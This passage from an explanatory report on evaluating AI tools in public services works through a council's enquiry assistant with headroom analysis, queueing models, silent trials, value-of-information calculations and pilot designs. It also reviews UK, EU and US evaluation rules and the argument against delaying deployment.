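Here λ is the cost-effectiveness threshold. The council's assistant produces no QALYs, so only the saving counts. Even an assistant that answered every enquiry without staff help would free only 20,000 hours, worth £600,000. The council can therefore turn down a £700,000 offer without a trial, unless the assistant would also give residents something valuable. At the supplier's figure of eight minutes, the headroom is £200,000.

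Headroom analysis is much better for ruling a tool out than for ruling one in, because it assumes that everything after the tool goes well. *Cost-effectiveness of artificial intelligence aided vessel occlusion detection in acute stroke*, an early HTA of software that finds blocked brain arteries in stroke patients, found the software potentially cost-effective. The researchers call checking this in clinical practice the most important next step. Any such model has to assume that finding more blockages leads to earlier treatment, and LungIMPACT showed how such a link can fail.

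### Simulating the queue

A discrete-event simulation is a computer model that moves individual cases through a service one event at a time, such as an arrival, start or finish. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* describes one that researchers at the university hospital in Hamburg built for chest X-rays. They recorded how often X-rays arrived and how quickly radiologists reported them over 1,408 examinations, and labelled eight kinds of finding by hand in 600 images. A simulated radiologist then worked through the list either in order of arrival or in the AI's order of urgency.

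An evaluator can model a product's effects on a service before the product is finished. In *Early health technology assessment of a primary care tool*, Koles, Ayabina and colleagues (2026) simulated headache care in Alberta with and without software that drafts a diagnosis and treatment plan from a patient's own answers, for a specialist to review. They took their inputs from published studies and experts. Some queues are simple enough to model with algebra alone. In *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024) set out the approach whose predictions later came close to the time savings observed in Chicago.

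The same algebra shows a conflict for the council. If an office has one adviser who is busy 95% of the time, and enquiries of 12 minutes arrive at random, the average wait is 19 × 12 = 228 minutes of working time.

| What the office does | Adviser busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 95% | 228 minutes |
| Assistant, same hours | 63% | 14 minutes |
| Assistant, same hours, 12.5% more enquiries | 71% | 20 minutes |
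| Assistant, hours cut until the adviser is as busy as before | 95% | 152 minutes |

The council can take most of the benefit as shorter waits or most of it as money, but it cannot count the freed time twice. The third row also shows that residents could be far better off even when no financial surplus remains.

The weakness of all these models is that someone has to specify how people behave. The Hamburg researchers drew arrivals from the pattern they had recorded, so GPs in their simulation could not respond to quicker reports by sending more patients. System dynamics, another kind of simulation, allows for such responses. The modeller represents the service as stocks, such as people waiting, and flows, such as new enquiries per week, and links them in feedback loops. In the council's case, shorter waits would attract more enquiries, which would lengthen the waits again.

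If that loop were strong enough to keep staff as busy as before, they would answer 150,000 enquiries a year and save no time. If it were weak, the £50,000 surplus would remain. The model gives the outcome for each strength, but the modeller has to guess the strength or use an estimate from another service.

### Running the tool in silence

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the tool processes live cases but staff do not see its output. *The silent trial* shows why this is worth doing even for a tool that has tested well. It describes a model that predicts whether a blockage is the cause of an infant's swollen kidney. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, the level of chance, on new patients. The researchers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for this, the AUC was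 between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. They also found that patients did not know how the hospital would use the model in their care, and considered this when designing the display.

The council could run its assistant this way for a month. Staff would answer about 8,300 enquiries as usual while the assistant drafted its own replies, and a benefits specialist would then mark a sample. This would catch the kind of legal error that the MyCity chatbot made, at no risk to residents.

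However, a silent trial is safe because nobody sees the software's output, and this also limits what the trial can show. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports on chest X-ray software that NHS researchers ran in shadow mode. It notes that automation bias (the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily) could not arise or be measured, because nobody saw the suggestions. Similarly, a silent trial of an assistant cannot show whether a tired adviser would send out a wrong draft, or whether the assistant would attract more enquiries.

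Evaluators can learn a little more from off-policy evaluation, which *AI as an intervention* recommends alongside silent trials before anyone pays for a randomised trial. It uses records of past decisions to estimate what would have happened if staff had followed the tool's recommendations. It works only if staff sometimes made the choices the tool recommends and the records include their reasons. The records also leave out residents who never contacted the council.

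Hospitals also have no agreed way to run silent trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review, finds that these trials vary widely in their terms and reporting, and that no formal guidance exists.

### What a small pilot shows

A pilot tests the tool with real staff and residents, so the council would learn whether the eight-minute figure holds despite interruptions, slow computers and doubtful drafts. But a small pilot can miss a system-level effect. If only five of the council's 60 advisers have the assistant, the queue hardly changes and residents notice no difference.

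The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* gives an example, with invented figures, in which a department randomly gives some civil servants an AI tool for writing briefing notes. They take an average of three hours and 15 minutes per note, compared with four hours and 55 minutes for colleagues without it, and the quality is about the same. The evaluators then multiply the time saved by the number of notes written across the civil service, with a warning that the result may not hold at scale.

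However, both groups wrote about five notes each. The people with the tool each gained more than eight hours without writing more notes, and the example doesn't show how they used that time.

### What an answer is worth

Value-of-information analysis helps to decide which of these unknowns deserves a study. The basic quantity is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI):

EVPI = E[max NB(d, θ)] − max E[NB(d, θ)]

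NB is the net benefit, d is the decision and θ is everything the council does not know. E means the average over the possible values of θ, and max means choosing the best available decision. The first term is the average net benefit if the council could learn θ before deciding. The second is the average net benefit of the best decision it can make today. The difference is the most the council should pay to remove the uncertainty. *A cost-effectiveness analysis of a preventive exercise program* interprets the figure this way in health care.

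Suppose for now that all the freed time is useful, and that growth in enquiries of 0%, 10% or 20% is equally likely.

| Growth in enquiries | Net benefit of buying | Result if the council knew in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | £50,000 | £50,000 (buy) |
| 10% | £10,000 | £10,000 (buy) |
| 20% | −£30,000 | £0 (do not buy) |
| Average | £10,000 | £20,000 |

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is £20,000 − £10,000 = £10,000 a year. If a study takes the first year of a five-year plan, its result can improve only the other four years. Perfect information for those years is worth about £36,700 after discounting at 3.5%, so a £100,000 study would cost this council more than the information could be worth.

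It might still be a good use of the government's money. Health economists multiply the figure by the number of people the decision affects. *Cost-effectiveness of a cardiac output-guided haemodynamic therapy algorithm in high-risk patients*, for example, counted all the patients in England who could expect to benefit over five years. If ten councils faced the same choice and the same growth, a shared answer would be worth up to £367,000.

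The analysis can also show which unknown to study. Suppose staff are equally likely to put all of the freed time to good use or only half of it.

| Growth in enquiries | All freed time useful | Half useful |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | £50,000 | −£50,000 |
| 10% | £10,000 | −£70,000 |
| 20% | −£30,000 | −£90,000 |

The average is now a loss of £30,000, so the council should not buy unless it learns more. Perfect information about both unknowns is again worth £10,000 a year. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* calls the value of learning just one of them the expected value of partial perfect information. Learning only how the time gets used is worth £5,000 a year. Learning only the growth is worth nothing, because even at zero growth the council would do no better than break even on average. A pilot that counted enquiries but ignored the freed time would not help this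 council decide, however accurately it counted.

The expected value of sample information is the value of a particular study of a particular size. It is always lower than the expected value of perfect information because no real study removes all doubt. The results depend on the probabilities the analyst chose and cover only the unknowns that somebody thought to include. If nobody at the council had considered extra enquiries, the calculation could not have revealed them.

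### Are extra enquiries a cost?

The calculations so far count each new enquiry as a £4 loss. That is right for a resident who rings because the assistant's first answer was wrong, and roughly right for one who would otherwise have found the answer on the website. It is wrong for a carer who was entitled to a benefit and had given up trying to get through.

At the Treasury's value for wellbeing, a week of worry that lowers someone's life satisfaction by half a point costs £125. If one extra enquiry in 31 spares a resident such a week, the extra enquiries are worth the £4 of staff time each one takes. The council's finance director could still reasonably object that the council has to pay the £4 from its budget but doesn't receive the £125.

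As with the referral sorter, the value of the freed time depends on how it is used. The 6,667 hours amount to about four full-time posts, but if the council's 60 advisers share them, each gains about half an hour a day. Unless the council cuts posts, overtime or temporary staff, the benefit has to come from something else, perhaps shorter waits or more home visits. With no extra enquiries, the assistant breaks even if three-quarters of the freed time goes to something worth £30 an hour. With 10% more enquiries, that share rises to 94%.

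### The pilot that would settle it

The obvious pilot would give the assistant to a random half of the council's advisers and time everyone. This would confirm the eight-minute figure but miss the wider effects, because residents do not choose their adviser and both halves would receive the same mix of new and old enquiries.

A better pilot randomises areas. Suppose the council has ten offices, each serving its own area. It picks five at random to get the assistant and counts every phone, email and in-person enquiry from all ten areas for a year. It asks a sample of people whether they had enquired about the matter before, whether they had previously given up, and what happened afterwards. It records each office's waits, overtime, temporary staff and home visits, starting several months before the assistant is introduced.

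If growth in enquiries normally varies between offices with a standard deviation of eight percentage points, a pilot in ten offices would estimate the assistant's effect only to within about 12 points either way. Twenty offices, perhaps shared between two councils, would narrow that to between seven and eight points. The council could then tell no growth from 25% growth, but not 10% from 15%. An error near the break-even point would cost little, though, because each percentage point is worth only £4,000 a year.

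### What official rules ask for

The UK government's guidance on AI interventions, last updated in July 2025, covers most of what such a pilot needs. It focuses on effects in use rather than technical benchmarks. The government advises evaluators to write a theory of change (its name for a programme theory) that includes unintended consequences, collect a baseline early, randomise where they can, and test in phases with a decision after each. For tools that enter complex systems, the guidance recommends methods that test the theory of change against many kinds of evidence. It also suggests a "pre-mortem", a meeting at which people imagine that the project has failed and explain why.

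The key principles do not mention queues, spillovers or induced demand by name. The guidance comes closest in another invented example, where a department replaces an old website chatbot with an AI one and measures satisfaction with the answers and the number of calls to its help centre. Satisfaction rises and calls fall, but the department had overhauled the whole website two months earlier, so the evaluators can conclude only that the chatbot contributed to these changes.

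In a third example, officers using AI to spot fraud reject 10% of 20,000 grant applications, and officers without it reject 5% of the same number. Because the same proportion of rejected applicants win on appeal in both groups, the government's analysts wrongly conclude that the extra rejections did not harm legitimate applicants. The officers using AI rejected twice as many applicants, so twice as many won on appeal. If 4% of rejections are overturned, 80 legitimate applicants were turned away with the AI and 40 without it, plus any who never appealed.

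The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's central guidance on evaluation, states that all policies, programmes and projects should be evaluated in proportion to their size and risk. Evaluation is mandatory only in a few cases, such as some regulations and international development assistance. Officials who apply for funding should discuss the scope for piloting in their first business case, budget for evaluation, and consider costs and benefits to society that have no price.

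The May 2026 revision of the *Magenta Book* added advice on Test and Learn, an approach with four stages: Explore, Co-design, Test and Grow. In the first stage, officials identify the riskiest assumptions, which for the council would be those about growth in enquiries and the use of freed time. They then try prototypes on a small scale and improve them. The *Magenta Book* says this does not replace a full evaluation of the finished service. The UK Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026) also highlights new advice to register evaluation plans in advance, which would make it harder to choose a flattering measure afterwards.

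The European Union has gone further and made one kind of advance assessment a legal duty. The European Commission's *Article 27* page sets out the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment. Before first using certain high-risk AI systems, a public body, or a private one that provides public services, must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
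- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

It must send the results to the authority that supervises the market and update them when something changes.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that entered into force that July, postponed the start of this duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. Public authorities that use high-risk systems already in service by the new date have until 2 August 2030 to comply with the AI Act. The amendment also lets a public body fill in parts of the assessment by referring to its data protection assessment. In EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026),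 campaigners welcome the duty's survival but worry that this shortcut could narrow it to data protection.

None of the six items concerns queues, demand or cost. A careful official could list patients in the routine queue among the groups affected, but the text does not require it. The duty also covers only the uses listed in one annex to the Act. A European council would have to do an assessment for a tool that judges who is eligible for essential benefits, but probably not for one that drafts answers to enquiries. The duty also excludes software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, which would normally include a tool for reading chest X-rays.

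*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a 2025 White House memo that requires American federal agencies to test high-impact AI in conditions that reflect real use before they deploy it. The agencies must also write an impact assessment, have an independent reviewer inside the agency look for gaps in it, and monitor the system after deployment.

Contracts can block any of these plans. Ho and colleagues describe a leading law school that nearly signed a licence forbidding any "test or review" of the AI product it was buying. The school got the clause removed at the last minute.

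### Playbooks for evaluators

The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), which draws on 30 experts, has four levels. They test whether the AI system performs as intended, whether people keep using the product, whether it changes what users think and do, and whether it improves outcomes such as learning or health. Each level has a minimum standard, which for the first is 30 to 50 examples of good conversations to check the system against. That is a sensible start for a small charity, but if the council's assistant answered all 50 of a random sample of enquiries correctly, its true error rate could still be nearly 6%, or about 5,800 wrong answers a year.

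The fourth level requires a comparison group, cost records, and either a frozen version of the product or a small number of tracked versions. Its guidance treats spillovers as a threat to the study, because people in the comparison group may get hold of the tool. Randomising whole schools or villages solves that problem. Evaluators who follow this advice may still not measure whether the product lengthens queues for people who never use it.

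J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* is organised around three decisions: what the theory of change is, whether the organisation can carry out the programme, and how to scale it up. J-PAL, which promotes randomised trials, argues that data on engagement and technical performance cannot show whether people's lives improve. It wants trials to compare AI with alternatives that do not use it, which would help a council that could hire three more advisers instead. It concedes that few studies have been completed.

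| Source | Force | Effects on the rest of the service |
|---|---|---|
| UK government guidance on AI | Advice | Advised, as unintended consequences |
| UK government, *Magenta Book* | Expected, rarely mandatory | Advised, as unintended consequences and wider costs |
| European Commission, Article 27 | Law from December 2027 | Absent, except as harm to affected groups |
| White House memo, in Ho and colleagues | Binding on US agencies | Only as general costs, benefits and risks |
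| Center for Global Development | Voluntary | Mentioned as a threat to comparisons |
| J-PAL | Voluntary | Advised, as unintended consequences |

Few governments do even basic measurement. The OECD's *Generative AI experimentation in government* reviewed official guidelines in 14 countries and found that monitoring and evaluation were a critical weakness.

### Trials take longer than model releases

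By the time a year-long pilot ends, the supplier may have replaced the version it tested. If a new version of the council's assistant halved the time again, to four minutes an enquiry, at the same price, the saving would double to £400,000 and each extra enquiry would cost £2. The surplus would then remain unless enquiries more than doubled. It would no longer matter whether enquiries had grown by 10% or 15%, even if an evaluator had spent the year finding out.

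This objection applies to estimates of what the tool can do, but it is much weaker for estimates of the service around it. A new model release does not add appointments to a CT scanner or change how a council uses a spare half-hour. These facts change slowly, so evaluators can measure them once and combine them in a simulation with the latest version's speed and accuracy. The UK government advises using rapid methods to check each change to a tool and repeating the full evaluation at intervals.

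Results from one place may also not hold in another. The kidney model, for example, failed on new patients. The same objection applies to a supplier's figures from elsewhere, but a service can repeat the cheap methods itself. A hospital can run a silent trial on its own patients and count its own free appointments before relying on anyone else's estimate of the benefit.

### The case against waiting

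The most serious objection to evaluating AI before deployment is that people suffer during the delay. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Risk of Standing Still* (2026) argues that health systems examine the dangers of new technology closely but treat doing nothing as safe. Politicians get blamed when a new tool causes harm, but seldom when a diagnosis comes too late because the health system didn't have the tool. Kenya has about 240 radiologists for more than 56 million people, so a scan that AI doesn't read may not be read at all. If institutions hesitate, patients and clinicians will use AI anyway, without supervision.

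The institute also objects to giving every tool the same scrutiny, since software that books appointments is much less risky than software that makes diagnoses. It still wants independent regulators to compare each tool with current care, match the approval process to its risk, and watch the tool closely afterwards. It also wants governments to start with tools that could do the most good, even if they are riskier.

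Much of this is compatible with early evaluation. To compare a tool with current care, a regulator needs an estimate of what would have happened without the tool, which a comparison group supplies. The disagreement is over whether to wait for that estimate, and the answer depends on how likely the tool is to work and how much harm it could do. Suppose a tool for 100 hospitals saves 200 lives a year if it works and causes 100 extra deaths a year if it does not. The table shows the average number of lives saved over five years.

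| Plan | 60% chance that it works | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Launch everywhere now | 400 | 925 |
| Launch in a random half, then extend or stop after a year | 520 | 853 |
| Wait a year for a trial elsewhere | 480 | 760 |

Launching in a random half of hospitals is the best plan if the chance that the tool works is between about 33% and 82%. Launching everywhere is better above that range, and waiting is better below it. If a useless tool would do no harm, perhaps because patients would otherwise get no care, launching everywhere always saves the most lives, and the institute's argument succeeds. The example assumes that one year is enough to find out whether the tool works, and that nobody would discover a failure without a comparison group.

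Before the results arrive, the people in charge of a staged rollout should also write a rule for stopping it. The council might decide to end the contract if specialists find serious errors in more than 1% of answers, or if after a year enquiries have grown by more than a fifth and few of the new ones come from people with an unmet need. The contract needs a break clause and must allow the results to be published. The council also has to keep its advisers until the year is over, as a screening programme would have to keep its radiologists, so it will save little money in the first year even if the assistant works as the supplier promised.
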